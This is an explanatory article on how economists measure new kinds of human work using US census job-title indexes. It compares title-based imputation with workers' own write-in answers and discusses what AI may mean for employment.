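# Measuring the New Human Work That AI Creates and Destroys

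## What counts as new work, and why it matters

In labour economics, "new work" means kinds of paid work that have only recently drawn enough people to need their own name. The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where the Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles and adds unfamiliar ones as they appear on its forms. Work counts as new when the index first lists its title, so additional employment in existing kinds of work is not new work.

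The distinction matters because new kinds of work keep appearing, which may explain why employment as a whole has not collapsed. Machines have been taking over paid tasks for two centuries and have shrunk some occupations drastically. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Feigenbaum and Gross about the American telephone monopoly AT&T, which brought mechanical switching to one city after another between 1920 and 1940. In each city, the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade. But while farming, textiles and mining also shed workers, paid activity spread into software, medicine, finance, entertainment and personal care. If new work does explain why employment has held up, the outlook for human work under artificial intelligence (AI) depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast new ones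 appear for people.

### Tasks, jobs, titles and occupations

Arguments about automation go wrong easily when "job" stands for four different things. Wind turbine technicians show the differences.

A task is a single activity. O*NET's *Wind Turbine Service Technicians*, a profile in a US government-sponsored database of occupations, lists twelve tasks, including repairing hydraulic and electrical faults, climbing the tower, keeping stock of spare parts and training other technicians. A job is the set of tasks that one person does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wind Turbine Technicians* reports 13,600 such jobs in 2024, with median pay of $62,580 a year.

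A job title is the detailed name of the work. "Technician, wind turbine" entered the census index in its 2010 edition. The titles workers use themselves are less consistent. O*NET lists a sample of ten that people in this occupation report, including "Field Service Technician", which doesn't mention wind.

A census occupation is a broader category into which the Census Bureau groups job titles before it publishes statistics. According to the Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* (2022), the index assigns more than 32,000 titles to 570 occupation codes, or about 56 titles per code. The *2018-onward Occupation Codes* from IPUMS, a major distributor of census data, list solar panel installers separately but not wind turbine technicians. Published census tables therefore include wind turbine technicians only within a larger group, without identifying them.

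Machines usually take over individual tasks, and a job can lose several of them without disappearing. Turbines already have electronic monitors that report faults, but a technician still has to travel to the site and make the repair. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, base their theory of automation on this bundling of tasks. They suggest that tasks stay together because splitting them up would take too much communication or require people to be in the same place at the same time. They give the example of business travellers' expense claims, which nobody handles as a profession because only the traveller knows why the money was spent.

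### Displacement and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects that most of this research now uses as its framework. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks from people to machines, and the reinstatement effect is the creation of new tasks that employers hire people to do because people have the advantage over machines. Both affect the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital.

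Suppose an economy spends equally on ten tasks and people do six of them, so workers receive 60 per cent of income. If a machine takes over one of the six, the workers' share drops to 50 per cent, and total income has to grow by 20 per cent before workers as a group earn as much as they did. If an eleventh task of equal weight then appears and people do that one too, they have six tasks out of eleven, and their share rises to about 55 per cent.

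Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this kind of accounting to industry data. They attributed the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the arrival of new tasks from changes in how industries divide their income. They did not observe new tasks directly, which is largely why other economists turned to lists of job titles.

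A simpler explanation for why employment held up doesn't involve new tasks. Machines make goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend, and their spending keeps workers busy producing more of what they produced before. The 20 per cent growth in income in the toy economy represents this effect. Economists have long used this argument. In 1891 the British economist David F. Schloss coined the phrase "Lump of Labour" to mock the opposite belief, that the amount of work is fixed, so whatever one worker does leaves less for the rest.

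Autor and colleagues identify a weakness in the argument. Demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only as long as the labour share holds steady. It did for much of the twentieth century, but since the early 2000s it has fallen in many industrialised countries, and in the United States by roughly six percentage points, or a tenth. Standard models, in which capital substitutes for labour smoothly and only in part, have trouble producing a fall of that size. Task-based models produce it easily because they allow machines to replace people completely in particular activities. Nothing in these models stops the list of those activities from growing until the labour share approaches zero. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then ended.

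However, the labour share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the range of paid activities has widened. Displacement alone would only lower the share and crowd people into fewer and fewer activities. New work would account for both facts, which is a good reason to take the idea seriously but weak proof, since a theory built to fit two broad trends will naturally fit them. The older account may also hold, because productivity can create more of the old work while new work appears beside it, and only measurement can show how much each has contributed. Reinstatement also fails if machines can do the new tasks more cheaply than people.

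### Necessary and scarce expertise

Whether growth brings new work or more of the old matters to workers mainly because not everyone can do every job. Jobs require expertise, meaning the capability to perform particular tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in their lecture slides *Expertise*, give two conditions for expertise to have economic value. It must serve a goal that has market value, and it must be scarce. Mastery of an obscure hobby is scarce but earns nothing because it doesn't meet the first condition. They compare a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both jobs are necessary because they prevent collisions, but most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while few can do the controller's job. Median pay is $36,370 for the guard and $137,380 for the controller.

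A count of jobs can mislead about who is gaining, because pay also depends on how scarce workers' expertise is. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson argue that accounting clerks lost mainly their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. Expertise may not explain all of this, since Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen partly because customers needed only so much accounting.

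New work, on this view, should meet both conditions, necessity and scarcity. The Census Bureau adds a title to its index only after enough people have reported it, so Autor and colleagues infer that somebody is paying for the work. Because the work is novel, they also expect few people to know how to do it, at least for a while. The inference about necessity is fairly secure, but scarcity is more of a presumption. "Conference planner" entered the index in 1990 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, and Autor and colleagues doubt that the two require comparable training.

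The index also blurs the line between new work and growth in existing work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Technician, fingernail", a title added in 2000. Nail care was not new by then, but its market had grown large enough to support specialists. New work can also go unlisted for decades. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next one, but "Airplane designer" was not added to the index until 1950. A new title therefore marks when demand for a specialism became common enough for census staff to notice, which may be long after someone first did the work.

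The expertise argument at least leads to predictions that would not follow from more work alone. Within the same census occupation, people with new job titles should earn more than similar people with old ones, and the difference should shrink as others learn the skill. Researchers can test both predictions with data on individual workers.

Even if new work fully replaces old work in the totals, it matters who benefits. Autor and Thompson (2026) observe in *Beyond Job Displacement* that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value. Factory workers displaced by machines, for example, rarely became programmers. Autor and Thompson reject the "lump of expertise fallacy", the idea that only so much novel expertise remains for people to master, and point to titles such as web designer, social media manager and data scientist, which US statistical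 agencies recognised only after 1990. But they also allow that in the AI era new expertise may arrive too slowly, or be too hard for displaced workers to acquire, to make up for the losses.

### What researchers can measure, and with which records

A researcher may want to know how much new work appears, how much old work disappears, or how long a new kind of work stays distinct and well paid. Each question needs different evidence, and no single source covers all three.

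The main evidence on the creation of new work comes from census write-ins and the census index. A write-in is a person's description of their job, in their own words, on a census form or in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large continuing household survey. Clerks look up the description in the index to find an occupation code. The Bureau revises the index when unlisted titles keep coming in, so researchers can date new titles by comparing editions. They can't use the index to measure destruction, because the Bureau doesn't systematically delete titles that fall out of use, in case they recur. Revisions can also change the published numbers when people's work hasn't changed. The Census Bureau reports that after it added entries for data science, coders assigned to one occupation answers they had been spreading across many, and the estimate for that occupation changed noticeably.

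Public census files usually include the codes but not the write-in answers. According to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*, the Bureau merges any code with fewer than 10,000 people nationally into a similar one. The write-ins are public for 1940 and 1950, but those for recent years are confidential and require special access.

US federal agencies share a list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification, in which wind turbine technicians have their own code, 49-9081. The list changes slowly. A 2009 Federal Register notice set out a plan to revise it in 2018 and every ten years after that, which puts the next revision in 2028. Census codes follow those revisions, according to CDC's *About Classification Systems*. O*NET takes occupations from this list, describes the tasks people do in them, and rates how important each task is.

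The Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, was a Labor Department reference work that described the main duties of workers under each job title. Economists use its 1939 and 1977 editions to see what jobs used to involve. Autor and Thompson compared the 1977 edition with O*NET's 2018 descriptions to work out which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. This is some of the best evidence on the destruction of work, but it covers only tasks within surviving occupations, and the two sources are four decades apart.

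Job postings reveal new work much sooner than official lists do. Employers name the role and the skills they want, so researchers can search millions of postings for titles that official lists don't yet include. Several economists have measured new work this way. But a posting shows what an employer hoped to hire, and it may lead to no hires or to more than one.

Resumes and online professional profiles list a person's jobs in order, with dates. A large collection can therefore show who moves into a new role, how long they stay and where they go next. Of the fast sources, this one gives the most direct evidence of whether new work lasts. However, people choose their own titles and sometimes inflate them. Office workers are also much more likely than roofers or cleaners to post profiles, so the data cover office work better than manual work.

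## How a job title gets its date

Researchers date a job title by the first edition of the census index that includes it. The Census Bureau adds titles to help its staff sort answers into occupations, and researchers later work out which ones were new. The date therefore depends on decisions by clerks, managers and economists.

### From a form to the index

*From a 6-Digit to a 4-Digit Code*, a set of slides by Laughlin, a Census Bureau specialist, follows one write-in answer from the American Community Survey through the coding system. The respondent gives "Web designer" as the title and "Develop websites" as the duties. A computer program (the autocoder) and a team of clerks look for the best occupation code, and they can also use the person's industry, education, age and place of residence. The web designer gets code 1032, "Web and digital interface designers".

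In the 2000 census, answers the computer couldn't handle went to a processing centre in Jeffersonville, Indiana, where clerks compared them with the entries in the index, according to IPUMS's *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker In the 2000 Public Use Microdata*. The Census Bureau has long produced such indexes. Later researchers start from the 1930 edition, which tied every title to one of 557 occupations, according to the Bureau's *1930 Census*.

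When clerks keep meeting a title that they can't match to any entry, they bring it to their managers. According to Autor and colleagues, the managers decide whether the title is distinct enough from those already listed and common enough to be added. The Census Bureau gives no number for how common a title must be, referring instead to unlisted titles that people have reported "numerous times".

A person who writes down an unlisted title is still counted, because clerks assign the best code available. Adding the title to the index may not change the published figures. When "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000, managers placed it under "Computer scientists and systems analysts", and the published tables showed only that broader group.

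Laughlin notes that the index also includes every title in the Direct Match Title File, a list tied to the federal Standard Occupational Classification. A title added this way may reflect the work of a classification committee more than unmatched answers, so it is weaker evidence that many people had already reported the title. Laughlin doesn't say how many such titles there are.

### Telling new titles from new wording

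The Bureau doesn't mark the titles it adds or list them separately, so a researcher has to compare two lists of roughly 30,000 titles each. Subtracting one list from the other would count far too many titles as new, because between editions the Bureau also renames outdated titles, adds new phrasings of existing ones and removes gendered forms such as "Key boy". Laughlin reports that the staff modified about 2,000 titles for the 2018 update, but that figure includes both additions and old titles that only moved to a different code.

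The economist Jeffrey Lin proposed separating real additions from the rest by tracking individual titles, because the broader occupation codes change for too many other reasons (*Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011). For example, the Bureau split lawyers and judges into two occupations after their numbers grew in the 1960s, though neither profession was new. More recently, nurse practitioners received their own code in 2010, but Laughlin estimates that about 52,000 of the people the Bureau had counted as registered nurses a year earlier were already doing that job.

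For the 1990s, Lin matched the 1990 and 2000 editions by computer, allowing for differences in typing, and then reviewed the unmatched titles by hand. That left 840 new titles out of 30,900. They included "Web designer", "Data recovery planner", "AIDS counselor" and "Dosimetrist", a person who works out radiation doses for patients.

Lin then built a second list without using the first. In internal records, the Bureau had flagged each title that was new to the 2000 system, given its 1990 occupation code if it had one, and explained any change. Lin accepted a title only if the Bureau had flagged it as new, it had no 1990 code, it wasn't an alternative name for another title, and the Bureau's comments didn't attribute it to a split, an adjustment or an old coding error. This produced 814 titles. Lin's main findings about where new work appears hold with either list, though the two lists, which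 are similar in length, may contain different titles.

The agreement was much worse for the 1980s, for which Lin had to rely on the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Its 1991 revision listed 830 new titles. Lin's stricter version kept only the 89 from the last review before publication, which were the most likely to reflect work that had appeared in the 1980s, according to the Dictionary. The definition of "new" can therefore change the count by a factor of nine, at least with that source.

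In 2024, Autor and colleagues extended the method to cover 1940 to 2018. They used the census index throughout, comparing each edition with the one before it, and hired a firm to type in the old volumes. Because the index comes from the same agency and serves the same purpose in every decade, their series is more consistent than that of Lin, who had to switch from the Dictionary to the index partway through.

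Their comparison begins with fuzzy matching, in which a computer looks for nearly identical titles, so that a stray hyphen doesn't make an old title look new. But spelling is a poor guide to meaning, so people have to review the candidates. "Drama therapist" and a hypothetical "Trauma therapist" differ by two letters but describe different work, and "Doctor" and "Physician" mean much the same despite having almost no letters in common. Autor and colleagues kept a title if it added a task specialism, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement. Among dentists, "Pediatric orthodontist" reflected a new group of patients and "Maxillofacial surgeon" a new type of service.

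The reviewers rejected "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already in the index, but they counted "Solar photovoltaic electrician", added in 2018, even though electricians had been listed for decades. The distinction is defensible, since wiring solar panels takes skills that other electricians may lack. But building applications is arguably a specialism within software too, and another reviewer might have accepted that title. The published counts are best read as the result of one careful set of choices. Those choices mostly guard against counting too many titles, because the manual review removes false additions. The review could still miss a new title that the computer wrongly paired with an old one.

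Autor and colleagues give these examples of titles that passed, two for each edition:

| Edition | Title with no obvious technological origin | Title plausibly linked to technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Acrobatic dancer | Automatic welding machine operator |
| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1960 | Pageants director | Textile chemist |
| 1970 | Mental-health counselor | Engineer computer application |
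| 1980 | Hypnotherapist | Controller, remotely piloted vehicle |
| 1990 | Conference planner | Circuit layout designer |
| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Technician, wind turbine |
| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

### What the date marks

The year in the table is the year of the edition, which covers the several years before it. If a title is dated 1950, census staff recognised it between 1940 and 1949. Researchers call this period the title's vintage, so "Artificial intelligence specialist" belongs to the 2000 vintage and "Cybersecurity analyst" to the 2018 vintage.

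The table lists tattooers as new in the 1940s and amusement park workers as new in the 1990s, but people did both jobs earlier. Autor and colleagues make the same point about mental-health counselors and sommeliers, who worked in earlier decades but were too few to justify more than a generic entry for counselors or restaurant servers. The title "airplane designer" took four decades after the Wright brothers' first flight to reach the index.

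The delay is sometimes shorter. Lin uses computer support specialists, who help people with desktop computers and database software, to argue that new titles follow real inventions. Those products spread widely only from the mid-1980s, and many of the support titles appear as new in the 2000 edition, about 15 years later. "Chat room host" entered the index in the same edition, almost certainly after a shorter delay. Because the delay varies this much, researchers can't work out when a job began by subtracting a fixed number of years from its title's date.

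A title's date works fairly well for economists who want to know whether paid work is changing, because they care more about when a specialism employs a noticeable number of people than about who did it first. It is less useful for judging how quickly an invention leads to jobs, because the measured time includes the Bureau's own delay.

The method also misses new work that keeps an old name. A software developer in 2018 used tools and did tasks that a developer in 1990 would not have recognised, but if the title was already in the index, that work isn't counted as new. The method can also count old work as new, when an occupation adopts a fashionable name for much the same duties and a reviewer mistakes the new name for a new specialism.

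### The check against Google Books

Autor and colleagues had no other list of new work to test theirs against, so they used the Google Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears each year in a large collection of digitised books. If new titles enter the index at about the right time, their use in English-language books should be rising at about the time the index adds them.

The researchers counted how often each job title, new or old, appeared in books in each year from 1940 to 2018. They divided each count by the total number of phrases of the same length in that year's books. This measures a two-word title against other two-word phrases and adjusts for publishers printing more books in some years than in others. They then compared the titles added in each decade with those already in the index when the decade began.

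In every group, the median new title entered the index in roughly the decade when its use in books peaked, or in the decade before. Census staff therefore usually added a title while its use was still growing or at its peak, rather than long afterward. Autor and colleagues read this as a sign that the index is a representative and somewhat conservative record. The pattern also holds separately for blue-collar, professional, personal service and business service occupations, which is reassuring because books might cover professors more closely than machine operators.

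The check supports the dates of whole groups of titles much better than the date of any one title, because a median can fall in the right decade while many individual titles come early or late. Autor and colleagues also had to leave out titles they could not find in the books, and those may be the obscure ones whose dates are least certain. A mention in a book also doesn't show that anyone held the job, because authors may write a lot about an occupation that employs very few people.

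The series ends in 2018, so a title that was still becoming more popular that year would appear to peak then, even if its use kept growing afterward. For the 2018 vintage, the check can therefore show that a title was becoming more popular, but not that its popularity had peaked.

### Gaps in the record

The dates depend on the Bureau's updates, which have been irregular. Autor and colleagues found in their 2026 study that the Bureau added very few titles in 1990 and 2010. They believe this reflects administrative priorities, not a lull in new kinds of work. If so, some of the work that became common during the 1980s is dated 2000, and some from the 2000s is dated 2018.

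A chart of new titles by edition would then show a slump followed by a burst, even if neither happened in the labour market. Lin's 840 titles for the 1990s may include part of such a backlog, and computer support is an obvious candidate because desktop computers had spread so early. To avoid the problem, the 2026 study merges the 1990 additions with those of 2000, and the 2010 additions with those of 2018. This makes the dates less precise, because each merged vintage covers about two decades. For example, "Technician, wind turbine" and "Cybersecurity analyst" fall into the same group, though the Bureau listed them in different editions.

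The 2026 study matches recent survey answers to the closest index title within the same census occupation. The Bureau revised its occupation codes so heavily between 1970 and 1980 that the researchers could not link recent answers to titles introduced in 1970 or earlier. They therefore count work as new only if its title has appeared since the 1970 edition. Mental-health counseling counts as new work in the 2024 study, which starts from 1940, but not in the 2026 study. Because the starting years differ, a difference between the two studies' results does not by itself show that new work has become more or less common.

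These gaps matter less for comparing occupations than for comparing decades. If the Bureau neglected the whole index in 1990, it presumably added both computing and catering titles late. The rank order of occupations within a merged vintage should then still hold, though the speed at which new work arrived remains uncertain.

### Editions after 2018

The published studies date only titles that appear in the 2018 edition or an earlier one. The 2026 study uses survey answers up to 2023, but it can't identify titles that were new between 2019 and 2023. The studies therefore don't cover new titles from the first years of generative AI. Their usual AI example, "Artificial intelligence specialist", had been in the index for more than two decades by then.

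The Census Bureau has kept revising the index. It made what it called minor revisions during the 2020 data year, when it added the data science entries and moved some titles from supervisors of personal care workers to a group of managers. The data science titles came through the committee route, because the Bureau added them to fit a new occupation in the 2018 federal classification. On its *Industry and Occupation Indexes* web page, last revised in September 2024, the Bureau says it continuously updates the lists through its review of census and survey answers.

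Since 2018, however, the Bureau doesn't appear to have issued a full edition of the kind researchers have compared, or a list of the AI titles it has added. Its notes on later revisions cover data science and personal services and include no title connected with generative AI. The working index may well contain such titles by now, but finding them would require comparing the current file with the 2018 edition and reviewing the differences, as Lin did for 1990 and 2000. Lin has posted the files from that comparison, including both editions, so anyone can repeat the procedure.

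But continuous updating makes titles harder to date. If a researcher has only the 2018 edition and a file from 2026, a title added in 2020 and another added in 2025 will look equally new. To separate titles added before generative AI from those added after it, the researcher would need copies saved at several points in between. For older decades, the printed volumes serve as those copies, because each one recorded the list at a known date.

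Until someone makes that comparison, official figures count people in new AI work under older headings. According to the Census Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Classification*, the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of US employment statistics, was still using 2018 occupation codes in June 2025, although its industry codes had been updated to a 2022 version. Someone who writes "Prompt engineer" on a form (a person who writes and tests instructions for AI systems) will get whichever existing code fits best.

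That code may well be a catch-all. Laughlin notes that before project management specialists had their own code, clerks probably filed many of them under "Managers, all other" or "Computer occupations, all other". Growth in the "all other" occupations could therefore look like an early sign of new work.

The 2024 figures show why this is risky. That year's survey showed an unexpected rise in "Office and administrative support workers, all other". The Census Bureau compared written answers from 2023 and 2024 and traced the rise to a planned change in its coding procedures, which had grouped together answers that clerks would previously have spread over several occupations. The Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other* (2025) warns that the increase probably does not reflect an actual change in the occupation. The Bureau has since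 adjusted the procedures, but the problem continued into the first several months of the 2025 survey.

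## How many people do new work

The census index and the public census files don't show how many people work under each title, so for years economists estimated the number from the titles. In 2026 Autor and colleagues published a much lower count, based on workers' descriptions of their jobs.

### Estimates from lists of titles

The usual estimate is called imputed employment, and it follows a method that Lin introduced. For each census occupation, the researcher works out what fraction of the titles are new and assumes that the same fraction of the workers do new work:

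people in new work = (new titles ÷ all titles in the occupation) × people in the occupation

Autor and colleagues illustrate the method with an occupation that has 200 job titles, 10 of them new to the index. Because 5 per cent of the titles are new, the researcher counts 5 per cent of the workers as doing new work. If 100,000 people work in the occupation, that comes to 5,000. The researcher then adds the results for all occupations to get a national figure.

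This estimate is right only if new titles employ as many people each as old ones do. If the ten new titles had 100 workers apiece, the true number would be 1,000, a fifth of the estimate. The estimate can also be too low, because the Bureau seldom deletes unused titles from the index. If 50 of the 200 titles have no workers left, the new titles are 10 of the remaining 150, or 6.7 per cent.

Lin argued that these errors are limited because most occupations have no new titles and only a few have many. In 2000, for instance, 29 of the 30 titles for network systems and data communication analysts were new. A worker in such an occupation is probably doing new work, unless most workers there hold the one old title.

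Lin also tested the assumption with a version of the Current Population Survey from April 1971, in which coders had assigned most workers a detailed title from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Lin compared each occupation's share of new titles with its share of workers in those titles. The share of titles explained 64 per cent of the variation in the share of workers across occupations, or 87 per cent when Lin counted only titles held by at least one surveyed worker. New titles held more workers on average than old ones, so here the imputed figure would be too low. But this evidence is thin, because the survey found workers in only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles, and most of the new titles had almost no surveyed workers.

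Autor and colleagues ran a larger test for their 2024 study, using write-ins from the 1940 census. Occupations with a bigger share of new titles had more workers in new titles, but the increase was less than proportional. The relationship was tighter when the researchers compared only how the occupations ranked. Imputation is therefore better at finding the occupations with the most new work than at measuring how much they have.

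### What the estimates show

The most widely cited result is that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. Autor and colleagues estimated this by counting the titles added between 1940 and 2018 in each of twelve broad occupational groups and dividing by the number of titles in the 2018 index, after adjusting for the few that the Bureau had removed. The share was 74 per cent for professionals, the group that added the most workers over that period, and 46 per cent for production workers, the group that added the fewest except farming. The researchers call these figures approximate.

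The shares are smaller over shorter periods. Lin estimated that 8.5 per cent of workers in 1980 did work that the 1965 catalogue of titles didn't include. The share was 8.2 per cent in 1990, measured against a 1977 catalogue, and 4.4 per cent in 2000, measured against a 1990 one. Lin warns against reading this as a slowdown, because the first two figures come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and the last from the census index, and the gaps between catalogues differ in length.

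In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) took similar shares from the 2024 study's replication data. They measured employment in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

| Year of employment | When the index added the titles | Share of that year's employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1930s | 9.7% |
| 1950 | 1940s | 26.7% |
| 1990 | 1980s | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 1990s | 11.4% |
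| 2018 | 2000–2018 | 9.9% |

Several of these numbers reflect how the Bureau updated its index as well as changes in the labour market. The 1950 share is inflated because the Bureau reorganised the index for that edition. The sparse 1990 update lowers the 1990 share and probably raises the 2000 one. The 2018 share looks close to the 2000 share, but it accumulated over 18 years instead of ten.

The share for 2000 also differs from Lin's. Both estimates impute employment by comparing the 1990 and 2000 editions of the index, but Lin's is 4.4 per cent and the 2024 study's is 11.4 per cent. The gap probably arises because the 2024 study accepted many more titles as new than Lin's 840. Small differences in who counts as a worker could hardly explain it.

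The percentages for different decades can't meaningfully be added together, because each is a share of employment in a different year. Suppose that titles from the 1980s held 4 of every 100 jobs in 1990. If the economy grows to 150 jobs by 2018 and those titles still hold 4, their share drops to 2.7 per cent. The share could be much higher or lower if employment in those titles has grown or shrunk. The five shares in the table add up to about 61 per cent, close to the 60 per cent estimate for 2018, but this is a coincidence. The sum includes titles from the 1930s, which were already in the index in 1940, and leaves out all the titles the Bureau added in its 1960, 1970 and 1980 editions.

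To combine periods properly, a researcher has to take all the titles added since a starting year and apply them to employment in one later year. Esposito and Zhang did this as a step towards comparing the work created with the work lost, and found that titles added since 1990 accounted for 20.1 per cent of employment in 2018. Adding the last two rows of the table would have given 21.3 per cent. The error is small only because the mix of occupations didn't change enough between 2000 and 2018 to make it larger.

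### Counting people by what they wrote

Imputation has weaknesses that better lists of titles can't fix. Researchers have to assume that a title reaches its full share of employment as soon as the Bureau adds it, but a new kind of work usually gains workers over years and may then lose them. In digitised books, the use of a new title typically falls by 20 to 50 per cent in the three to five decades after it enters the index. Researchers also often assume that, within an occupation, new titles are equally common across the country, though job postings suggest that they are more common in cities. An estimate for a whole occupation can't separate the people doing its new work from those doing its old work, so it can't show whether the two groups differ in age, schooling or pay.

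For the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues went back to the write-ins in the complete 1940 and 1950 censuses and in the confidential American Community Survey files from 2011 to 2023, except 2012 and 2013, which lacked necessary information. They kept employed people aged 16 to 64 who had earnings, and dropped unpaid family workers and the military. That left about 18.4 million people in the recent survey. The 1950 sample has about 6.6 million, because that census asked only one person in five about earnings.

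To match people's answers with the index titles, the researchers first corrected spelling, removed punctuation and wrote out abbreviations in both, so that "C.E.O." became "Chief Executive Officer". A program then compared each person's answer with the index titles for the same occupation and picked the closest one. The person counted as doing new work if the match was good enough and the Bureau had added that title since the starting year.

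For the historical censuses, the program used word embeddings. A language model turns each phrase into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to phrases with similar meanings, and the program scores how close two lists are. This can link "physician" to "doctor". For the recent survey, the researchers had to work inside the Census Bureau's secure computing system, which couldn't run that model, so they compared spelling instead. The program cut each phrase into overlapping three-character pieces and scored how many pieces two phrases shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. This can link "Wind turbine tech" to "Technician, wind turbine", which share many pieces, but not "physician" to "doctor", which share none.

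Because most people do work that has existed for a long time, the researchers accepted a match to a new title only if it scored at least 0.7 with word embeddings or 0.5 with three-character pieces. Otherwise, they counted the person as doing existing work. They set no minimum for old titles. The index also has vague titles such as "Aircraft worker, n.s." (for "not specified"), some of which the 2024 study counted as new. Nobody writes "n.s." on a survey form, and without it "Aircraft worker" would match many answers from people whose work wasn't new, so the 2026 study counts all such titles as old.

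With this method, 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 were in titles added since 1970. If that share held for the 161 million full-time-equivalent workers whom Esposito and Zhang count in 2018, about 29 million would be in such titles. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers were in titles added since 1930. The recent figure covers about five decades of new titles and the older one two, and multiplying the 1950 share by 2.5 to adjust for this gives 18.0 per cent. But employment in new titles is unlikely to build up at a steady rate, so Autor and colleagues don't conclude that new work was equally common in both periods. The reorganised 1950 index may also have raised the older figure, because the researchers took their list of new titles from the 2024 study.

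Most of the researchers' choices lower the count. Their list of titles stops at 2018, and their strict threshold means that doubtful cases count as old work. People also tend to describe their jobs briefly, so an engineer in a new specialism who writes only "engineer" will match an old, general title. Other errors could raise the count. Spelling can be misleading, so a trauma therapist's answer might match the new title "Drama therapist". The researchers report that their findings held when they moved the threshold. This is reassuring about the threshold, but it does little to test the effect of brief answers.

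### One worker in three, or one in five

Autor and colleagues also imputed employment for the same period, so the two methods can be compared directly. Imputation from the share of index titles added since 1970 implies that 32.8 per cent of workers do new work, while people's own write-in answers give 18.3 per cent.

The size of the error varies widely by occupation. Among sales workers, imputation gives 44.9 per cent and the write-ins 7.3 per cent, a sixfold overestimate. This is probably because the index contains many narrow sales titles that few people hold, while most shop workers give a general description that has been in the index for decades. The overestimates are also large in transportation (25.1 against 7.2 per cent) and in farming and mining (23.9 against 6.6). Among technicians, the two methods give almost the same figure, 38.6 and 39.4 per cent. Health services, which covers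 aides and assistants more than doctors, is the only group in which imputation gives a clearly lower figure, 43.0 per cent against 53.7.

The correlation between the methods is 0.91 for each occupation's share of all new work, but only 0.51 for the share of each occupation's own employment that is new. The first figure somewhat overstates how reliable imputation is, because large occupations will contain much of the new work under almost any method. The second removes the effect of size, so it is the better guide to whether, say, construction has a higher rate of new work than office administration.

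Imputation appears to do worst with the newest titles. In a sample of 1.8 million people whom the researchers followed from the 1940 census to the 1950 census, 2.2 per cent held titles from the 1930s in 1940, and 4.9 per cent held titles from the 1940s in 1950. The imputed shares are 9.7 and 26.7 per cent, more than four and five times as high. Some of the gap has other causes, including the reorganised index, the vague titles that the 2026 study no longer counts as new, and the sample's restriction to people who worked in both years, which leaves out those who had just started their careers. But the pattern fits with new titles gaining workers slowly, and it is a good reason to be wary of any imputed figure for work that appeared in the last few years.

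### Why 60 per cent and 18.3 per cent can both be true

The two headline figures differ mostly because the 60 per cent counts new work since 1940 and the 18.3 per cent counts it since 1970, so the gap does not by itself mean that one figure is wrong or that new work has collapsed. Moving the starting year to 1970 while still imputing lowers the estimate from about 60 per cent to about 33, and replacing imputation with write-ins lowers it to about 18. These steps are approximate because the 2024 figure describes a single year, the 2026 figure averages over a dozen, and the two studies treat vague titles differently.

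The figures are compatible, but the 2026 results weaken the claim that most Americans now do work that didn't exist in 1940. If imputation overstated new work since 1940 as much as it does new work since 1970, the true share would be about a third. The overstatement may well be smaller, because workers have had much longer to move into jobs with titles from the 1940s and 1950s, but some of those jobs have since become less common while their titles remain in the index. Matching write-ins can't settle this because researchers can't link today's answers to the older titles. "A majority" is a reasonable reading of the title counts, but so far it hasn't been confirmed by counting people.

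### Where new work moved

Production and clerical jobs, which paid around the middle of the range, together accounted for 42 per cent of employment in new work in 1950, but only 18 per cent in 2011–2023. The share in professional and managerial jobs, the two best-paid groups, rose from 15 per cent to 41 per cent. Autor and colleagues based these figures on write-ins in both periods.

But the workforce moved in the same direction, which explains much of the shift. The table compares six of the twelve groups' shares of all employment with their shares of employment in new work.

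| Occupational group | All employment, 1950 | New work, 1950 | All employment, 2011–2023 | New work, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 28.4% | 26.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Clerical and administrative | 15.1% | 15.7% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Professionals | 6.4% | 7.4% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Managers | 7.2% | 8.0% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Technicians | 1.7% | 1.2% | 5.7% | 12.3% |
| Health services | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 9.6% |

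Professionals now hold 22.8 per cent of all jobs and the same share of jobs in new work, so they are as likely as the average worker to have a new title. New work is unusually common among technicians and in health services, which are much smaller groups. The steady appearance of new specialisms may be why professional employment grew so much, rather than a result of that growth, but a comparison of two periods can't separate cause from effect.

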